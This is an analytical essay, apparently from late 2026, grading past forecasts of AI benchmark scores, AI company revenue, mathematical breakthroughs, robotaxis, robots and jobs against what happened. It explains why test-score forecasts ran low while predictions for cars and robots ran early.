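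The three contests appear to provide a long list of underestimates, but many of them concern the same events. MATH and MMLU were in both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament, and Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast them as well. Grouping the clearest misses by the AI system responsible makes the list much shorter:

| System and result | Forecasts that were much too low |
| --- | --- |
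| DeepMind's Chinchilla, 67.5% on MMLU, 2022 | Hypermind's from 2021 |
| Google's Minerva, 50.3% on MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind's from 2021, Lifland's and Samotsvety's |
| OpenAI's GPT-4, 86.4% on MMLU, March 2023 | Hypermind's from 2022 |
| OpenAI's and Google's models, Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Both groups' in the persuasion tournament, and Christiano's |

Even these four mistakes are not fully independent, since all the systems were large language models and companies were spending more on each generation. Three of the four also came within about a year of one another. A single misjudgment in 2021 about how fast such models would improve could have led a forecaster to make most of these mistakes.

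The forecasters were not independent either. Some took part in more than one contest, and at least one team in the persuasion tournament quoted Steinhardt's results from July 2022 as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". This probably helped the team, but it means the tournament was not a fresh test, because some forecasters already knew about the earlier miss.

Some of the results that forecasters failed to predict already existed but had not been published. One person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament declined to answer the MMLU questions because he knew GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it. An insider would have had a large advantage on that benchmark over even the best outside forecaster.

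The choice of test also partly explains the size of the errors on MATH. Because a record score can't fall, a forecast of 12.7% made when the record was 6.9% could be at most about six points too high, but up to 87 points too low. Designers want tests that current systems fail, so new benchmarks usually start with low scores, and the largest errors in points will tend to be underestimates even if forecasts are too high just as often as too low. Percentiles don't have this problem, and by that measure Hypermind's forecasters and the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

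## Expert panels, year-ahead surveys and a published scenario, 2024 to 2026

From late 2024, people with very different outlooks forecast the same few measures of AI progress. The forecasts came from AI enthusiasts, prominent academics, members of the public, and a published scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The enthusiasts predicted most test scores for 2025 fairly well. Nearly everyone underestimated how much money AI companies would earn, and very few people expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2026.

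### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and tracks AI benchmarks, later scored the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The questions suited respondents who expected this much from AI, since about half concerned skills that AI would need to automate AI research.

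| Measure | Best result respondents saw at first | Median forecast | End of 2025 | 80% ranges containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
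| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The last column comes from the roughly one-third of respondents who also gave a range they were 80% sure of. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, which is close to perfect calibration. Because everyone was forecasting the same five scores, this is much weaker evidence of calibration than several hundred separate forecasts would be.

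FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. Each has an answer, such as a number, that a computer can check. Epoch AI built the benchmark with money from OpenAI. AI Digest (2025) notes that OpenAI has access to all the problems and solutions except 50 that Epoch AI holds back.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because two errors happened to balance. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. The median was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

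The RE-Bench forecast is also less certain than it looks. The benchmark has seven open-ended problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the best score of 2025, but on only five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have done better.

Misleading starting points probably caused some of the other errors. AI Digest told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct record gives 72%, which halves the 20-point error. On SWE-bench Verified, later respondents saw a record of 72% for o3, but o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey's rules allowed only one. The record with one attempt was 62%. Epoch AI found it puzzling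 that scores had not risen further by the end of the year, but respondents who thought AI was already at 72% would naturally have forecast too high a score.

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave the cybersecurity rating a 60% chance of rising during 2025, the rating for the models' ability to act autonomously 65%, and the rating for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 30%. Epoch AI counted all three as having risen, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons verdict is debatable because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest at first said this made the question impossible to settle.

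Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but chance could easily explain the difference.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers who already followed AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the persuasion tournament in 2022, sought out prominent people whom policymakers might consult. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and answers five or six questions roughly every month. Its first members were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. They receive about $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes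 for accuracy.

About 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part, and others joined on a colleague's recommendation. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the first group and 28% of the second. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results.

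The institute's staff write the questions, drawing on research papers, public statements by AI leaders, and suggestions from advisers and panel members. Some answers will depend on the panel's own opinion, as with a question that asks members to predict whether the panel will say in 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert gave "rapid" a 23% chance. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of this result after readers objected that predicting the panel's opinion is not the same as predicting AI progress.

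Other questions concern measurements, and several of the forecasts on them have proved too low. The table combines figures from the institute with later ones from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey |
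| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

When the panel made its FrontierMath forecasts, the best score was 19%. AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than four years early, and only 23% of the experts had expected a score of even 90% by that year. Epoch AI released a revised set of problems in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. But the revision is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

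The experts seem to have been more cautious about FrontierMath than AI Digest's volunteers. Todd, who considered himself more bullish than most of the panel, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Months earlier, the volunteers had predicted 40% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* also gave reason to think scores could rise quickly. It reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, when none had scored above 29% in a single run.

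Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached the score that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

These scores are noisy, though. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that they came from only 15 problems, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The median expert had in effect predicted that AI would solve two problems in 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 was a smaller advance than the scores suggest.

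The forecast for AI assistance at work may not be an underestimate, because the panel may have expected too much growth even though it predicted too low a level. Murphy and colleagues had told the panel that AI assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024. The economists behind that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecasters expected the share to double by the end of 2025, but it rose by about 40% from the revised midpoint.

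### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after more data came in.

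At a pace of 50%, six months of the story take a year in reality. For example, leading AI companies in the story reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, about six months after publication, so on this measure the world moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace. At the overall pace of 65%, the world would have been about three months behind the story by the end of 2025.

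Coding benchmarks were one of the larger shortfalls. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, so progress was behind the scenario on that measure too. Computing power grew mostly at the predicted pace.

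The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, such as benchmarks and revenue. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, but they thought both were worse guides. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their forecasting model but 66% of the pace in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

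The scenario was too fast on most of its numbers. Todd notes that it described the course of events its writers considered most likely, and that their most likely dates were earlier than their median dates, so slower progress than the scenario described doesn't prove that their medians were too early. He put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and considered it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined.

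### What the companies would earn

Even *AI 2027* underestimated the AI companies' revenue, the only measure on which it was too slow. Revenue reflects demand for AI rather than its abilities, but forecasters of every outlook tried to predict it. They usually forecast annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In March 2025, the median forecast from the nine people who answered Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024) was $17.5 billion, close to the figure from AI Digest's respondents.

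| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Digest: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Metaculus: the same three companies | $17.5 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| LEAP superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
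| Todd: leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known |

An outdated starting point explains part of AI Digest's result. The $4.7 billion in the survey relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the three companies' true total at the end of that year was probably about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the better starting point gives

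6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $22 billion

which still leaves more than half of the error. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, when many respondents were assuming that it would double or triple.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic together at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach between $200 billion and $250 billion by the end of December. They could therefore reach the figure Todd forecast, although in October he thought this was his only forecast that might prove too high.

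The first five forecasts in the table were all too low, but one boom in AI spending caused all five errors.

### Todd's comparison and other self-assessments

Todd's October 2026 comparison also covers his own record. In March 2025 he had argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030 and described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He judged that about three of these informal predictions were on track and three or four had underestimated the pace of progress.

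He counted three of his formal LEAP forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as much too slow. The slow ones were for FrontierMath and for LiveCodeBench Pro, on which he had expected 23% by the end of 2026. He did better on the length of tasks AI can complete, predicting six hours by the end of 2026 when most of the panel predicted three.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine and assessed his own work, and his conclusion that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports the view he argued for in 2025. But he published his misses along with his successes, and the FrontierMath numbers don't depend on his judgement.

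The timing of the comparison is a bigger problem. By October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high, so a count of misses at that point will include too many underestimates. The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem because all its forecasts were for the end of 2025, and its benchmark errors were more evenly balanced. Some of LEAP's misses are too large for timing to matter, such as a forecast of 75% for 2030 that AI beat in 2026.

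Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, also graded her own forecasts before their deadline. In January 2026 she gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If she was well calibrated, AI should do about five of the ten. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she judged that by 13 August it had probably done three: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple story game, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done a fourth, producing mathematics research good enough for a top journal, but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

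Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count only weakly supports this, because if the five successes were spread evenly over the year, about three should have come by mid-August. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

Todd judged company leaders only slightly too optimistic, but by his rule of thumb, something they said would happen in six months would take six to 18. At 18 months, AI would be moving at a third of the predicted pace, which is more than a slight error. In *AI 2027*, by comparison, six months of the story took eight or nine months in reality.

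AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September 2026 the website had settled five prominent predictions and judged that four had failed. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. These verdicts are partly compatible with Todd's, since a prediction can miss its deadline and come true a year later. The website also looks for the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than what company leaders usually say.

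### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest errors, measured in years, concern problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the most important, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

According to Todd, OpenAI's AI solved another problem in September 2026, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

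In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answering the latest AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. AI did it about 28 years earlier. A median date of 2054 does allow for some chance of early success. If the chance were the same every year, the probability of a solution within the first 21 months would be

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 4%

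so a well-calibrated panel would see a surprise this large about once in 25 questions. Because the survey asked when a laboratory could do the task within a year, not when one would finish it, the error may be up to a year larger.

LEAP's members were less pessimistic, but they also had more recent evidence. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, rising to about 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave a chance below 30%. Todd's own estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%, which he called "woefully off".

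A few people had expected faster progress. According to Todd, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI solved one first, but Hassabis's timing was off by only a few months.

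In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also helped to run LEAP, said Hassabis's remark was the biggest influence on his forecast. He put the chance at 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% by 2040. He gave only 2% for 2027 because of the Clay Institute's rules. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians.

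Under these rules, the institute cannot recognise the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028, so LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve to "no". Todd's 7% and the median expert's 10% will then count as slightly too high, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. The answer for 2030 is uncertain. The institute's announcement on the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication, and a delay that long would push recognition of the Navier–Stokes solution to 2033.

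## Predictions about driverless cars, robots and jobs that came too early

Unlike forecasts about mathematics, forecasts about cars, robots and some jobs mostly overestimated progress. Companies promised driverless taxis for 2019, 2020 and 2021. AI researchers gave robots an even chance of folding laundry by the end of 2021, and Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. These predictions were made in the same years as many of the underestimates, so any count of forecasting errors has to include them.

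### Promises of driverless taxis, 2016 to 2019

In August 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have high volumes of driverless cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021. The press release, reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), described a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It would reach level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning that nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within a set area and conditions. Ford expected to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016.

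The ride-hailing company Lyft made bolder predictions. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, a 2016 essay, its co-founder Zimmer expected driverless cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years and private car ownership to "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. Slides by Castor, also of Lyft, added a target of one billion driverless rides a year by 2025.

General Motors (GM), the owner of the driverless-car company Cruise, told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019. According to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017), GM's president, Dan Ammann, said each car could eventually earn several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary GM vehicle. The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quotes him adding the condition "if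 we continue on our current rate of change".

Elon Musk has been predicting dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2013. In April 2019 he told investors he was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* reports that he expected more than a million of them in 2020, and that owners would send their own cars out to pick up passengers.

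| Company | Promise | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford (2016) | High-volume driverless taxis in 2021 | No service by then or since |
| Lyft (from 2016) | Most rides driverless by about 2021, and a billion a year by 2025 | The largest US service, Waymo's, provides about 26 million a year in late 2026 |
| GM (2017) | Fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | Cruise started later, stopped in 2023 and closed in 2024 |
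| Tesla (2019) | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Service began in June 2025, with about 1,300 vehicles by December 2026 |

None of these statements came with a probability, and all of them helped sell something to investors, partners or the public. An executive can announce a date because it attracts money and staff, while privately expecting to miss it. In 2018 a person with direct knowledge of the technology at Cruise, GM's driverless-car unit, told The Information that driverless cars were probably a decade away from wide use in major cities. That pointed to about 2028, nine years later than the date GM had given investors, and now looks much closer to the truth.

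The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives, compiled in 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of them had come due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. If each prediction had been given a date it had an even chance of meeting, about nine should have come true. The 18 misses are not independent, because the whole industry shared the same view of how soon the software would be ready. Brooks also doesn't count a car as driverless if remote staff sometimes help it, so a more lenient judge might count one or two of the predictions as correct.

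### Robotaxis in late 2026

Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian tens of feet after another vehicle hit her. GM suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024.

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, then took the lead. It served five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provides more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, its yearly total would be 26 million, or 2.6% of what Lyft had expected from its own fleet by 2025. California accounted for a record 357,000 or so trips a week in September. But Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty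 Miles Are Piling Up*).

Freeways have been a particular problem. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another closure, near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways from 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It says the recent construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

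Tesla's robotaxi service is growing quickly from a small base. It began in Austin with about a dozen cars and a Tesla employee in each. In October 2026 Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin in a week without anyone supervising from inside the cars. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that this was Tesla's best week, while the Waymo figure it was compared with, 406,000 miles, was a weekly average from the spring. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, while Tesla's best week was 558,000.

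By December Tesla's robotaxi fleet had passed 1,300 vehicles, about a thousandth of what Musk had expected in 2020. Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* found it unclear whether that included miles with a supervisor on board. Amazon's Zoox is the only other US competitor with cars on the road, and it operates in small areas of a few cities.

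GM's estimate of earnings per car now looks much more accurate than its date. Brooks puts Waymo's annualised revenue at about $350 million at the end of 2025, from a fleet that had numbered about 1,800 cars in August. Even if the fleet had grown by half since August, each car was bringing in well over $100,000 a year. A car that lasted three or four years at that rate would bring in the several hundred thousand dollars that Ammann had described, though Waymo has to cover costs such as remote staff, cleaning and repairs out of that revenue.

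### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and now runs a company that builds warehouse robots. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought he was very pessimistic. Eight years later, he judged that his predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

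Most of the predictions Brooks made on January 1, 2018 take the form "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he predicted that before 2028 driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, and robots would not help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as bathing and getting out of bed. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared both correct without waiting for 2028. Both look safe, since Waymo would have to expand from 14 cities to 50 by the end of 2027 to prove the first wrong, and Brooks knows of no reliable demonstration of even one of the care tasks.

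A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" fails only if it happens before then, and is correct even if it never happens. A long run of successes therefore shows that Brooks was right to reject the hype, but is weak evidence that his own dates were accurate. When he also gave a latest date, he sometimes did worse. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks this prediction is in "grave danger" because hardly any city has considered it.

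His clearest underestimate was about driverless taxis, the main product the car companies had promised. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. By the end of 2024, eight years early, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this". Ford had promised its taxis for 2021 and GM for 2019. On this milestone, the best-known sceptic was therefore off by more years than the executives were, though the comparison is rough because the companies had promised large fleets.

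Brooks answers that the cars aren't really driverless. Remote staff advise them when they get stuck, which he says is thought to happen every few miles. People recruited through an app earn about $20 for jobs such as closing doors passengers leave open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off thousands of traffic lights. Waymo's cars sent more requests for confirmation than remote staff could handle quickly, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city.

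This is a fair criticism of what the companies promised, but it justifies only part of his prediction, because passengers do get a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks also dropped the objection when he assessed his prediction about 50 cities, where accepting remote help made no difference to the result.

He has also underestimated progress more recently. In January 2026 he said Tesla was years away from any realistic use of taxis without steering wheels. Tesla put the first ones into service in Austin that September, and by December they were also running in Dallas. In mid-2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year, but it had passed that number by September.

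One of Brooks's successes is debatable. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling the prediction. He was right that something important would arrive and that researchers had already published the key idea. But language models are deep neural networks, so they extended deep learning rather than replacing it. Brooks also admits he had no idea the breakthrough would be language models.

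### Household and humanoid robots

Like the companies, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected too much of robots, in laundry and other tasks, though most of them had no product to sell. Their combined forecast for when general-purpose robot hardware could assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions was 8.4 years, or late 2024. Levermore found that no robot had done this by February 2023, although the forecast was not yet due.

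Robots probably could not fold laundry or build LEGO sets to the survey's standard at the start of 2026. Brooks wrote then that companies' videos mostly showed robots pinching objects between two fingers, painfully slowly. He had seen no video of a robot handling several small objects in one hand, or feeling for something it couldn't see, as people do all the time. Suction grippers, which pick up items by a flat surface, have improved a great deal in warehouses, but hands with fingers have improved very slowly.

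Promises about humanoid robots now resemble those made about driverless cars in 2017. One company's chief executive has predicted that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030. In April 2026 Tesla was installing production lines for its humanoid, Optimus. Brooks reported in January that humanoids had batteries that lasted only minutes, could not get up after a fall without help, and were unsafe to stand near while they walked. Companies that planned to put them in homes intended to have a person operate them remotely. Some industry leaders told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that the robots were overhyped.

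Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells warehouse robots with a different design. But he has been too hopeful about robots too. In 2018 he thought that as early as 2025 a laboratory might demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. By January 2026 he had seen nothing close to it and doubted that anyone would deploy such a robot this decade. In 2019 a car manufacturer and a robot company released a film of a humanoid robot delivering a parcel on a wide pavement with three steps. In 2026 Brooks thought robots were not much closer to doing even that reliably.

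The survey panel, the executives and Brooks had very different reasons to make predictions, but all three expected some robots too soon, so sales talk can explain only part of the error.

### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

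AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a failed prediction because the number of US radiologists grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Researchers project that the supply will grow another 25.7% by 2055 and that the shortage of radiologists will persist.

These figures are good evidence against Hinton's advice. Specialist training takes about five years in the US, so a doctor who began it in 2016 would have qualified around the date he gave and found plenty of work. The figures are weaker evidence against his forecast that software would do the job better than radiologists. Even if software were better at finding tumours in scans, hospitals could continue to hire radiologists, because they also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Testing the forecast would require comparing software with radiologists across the whole range of their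 work in 2021.

### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The deadline passed that September, and AI Forecast Ledger lists the forecast as missed. Amodei said in October that the forecast had already come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

The disagreement is partly about whose code he meant. If he meant all the code programmers produce anywhere, the forecast was almost certainly far too early. If he meant code at companies like his own, he may have been right or only a little early. He didn't specify which in advance, and choosing the narrower reading after the deadline makes a forecast easier to meet.

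People also disagree about how to count. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines by hand and AI writes 900, of which the programmer throws away 600. AI wrote 90% of all the lines, but of the code that remains it wrote

300 / (300 + 100) = 75%

Counting hours of work would give another answer, since the programmer may have spent most of the day deciding what the program should do and checking the result. So a correct forecast about lines of code wouldn't have implied that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs.

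AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Read broadly, Amodei's prediction was too early, but probably by a few years at most.

### From a demonstration to wide use

A demonstration can succeed even if the machine fails far too often for everyday use. Suppose a driverless car makes a serious mistake on one trip in 1,000. The chance that it completes 20 demonstration trips without one is

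0.999^20 ≈ 98%

If driverless cars made a serious mistake about once in every 1,000 trips, they would make about 500 a week at Waymo's volume of half a million weekly trips. Investors who had watched 20 trips would have learned almost nothing about how often the cars make such mistakes.

Ruling out the rarest failures takes an enormous amount of driving. In the US, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. A company would need to cover about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than human drivers, because a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of doing so (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). Ford's 30 test cars would have taken a century to cover that distance if each had driven 100,000 miles a year. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by mid-2026, according to Lambert, six years after the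 company began counting.

Mistakes in driving or medicine can also do more harm than mistakes on a written test. A language model can set a benchmark record while getting one question in ten wrong, and nobody is hurt. Cruise stopped operating after it had one terrible accident and failed to be open about its safety problems. Waymo must now convince California that its cars can recognise construction zones before they can return to freeways. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would need someone to take responsibility for the cancers its software missed.

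People often do the parts of a job that a machine can't, which makes the machine look closer to wide use than it is. Brooks notes that companies' live demonstrations of humanoid robots handling objects rely on a remote operator, and that every delivery by a food robot involves at least three people. This help costs money, and the power cut in San Francisco showed that there may not be enough of it when many machines need it at once.

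Physical work adds further difficulties. A car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints and can fall over. Brooks argues that companies are also training robot hands on the wrong data, which neglect the forces involved in gripping and moving objects.

The predictions that were furthest off tend to involve tasks that combine several of these problems. Household robots need to be dexterous, safe around people and able to cope with homes their makers have never seen. Radiology involves less physical work, but rare errors can be dangerous, and someone is legally responsible for them. Programmers can usually run code, find the mistake and try again, and Amodei's forecast about programming was probably the closest of the group. These are only a handful of cases, but the errors in the 2016 survey fit the same pattern.

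## Analyses of why the forecasts were too low

Forecasts of AI test scores were mostly too low, whereas self-driving cars and robots arrived later than predicted, partly because of rare failures and the difficulty of physical work. Forecasters have since blamed their low forecasts on poor extrapolation, methods they didn't foresee, small prizes and wrong guesses about what laboratories would publish. Most of these explanations are forecasters' accounts of their own mistakes. No experiments seem to have tested them, but one can check whether each explanation fits the errors.

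### Reading scores on a straight line

In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. One reason he gives for the low forecast is that he treated every percentage point as the same amount of progress. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Doubling can't be the right rule for high scores, because a system that scores 60% has no room to double. Log-odds work at both ends of the scale. They are the natural logarithm of the share of problems a system gets right (p) divided by the share it gets wrong:

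log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 2% has −3.89 and 98% has +3.89. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 67%. If a test has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, a steadily improving system will gain points slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Converting the scores to log-odds makes that S-shaped curve nearly straight.

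The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, up to the end of 2025. Extending that rise for nine more months on a straight line gives

40.7 + 0.75 × 38.7 ≈ 70%

In log-odds, the score rose from −3.89 to −0.38, a gain of 3.51. Nine more months at that rate gives

−0.38 + 0.75 × 3.51 ≈ 2.25, or about 90%

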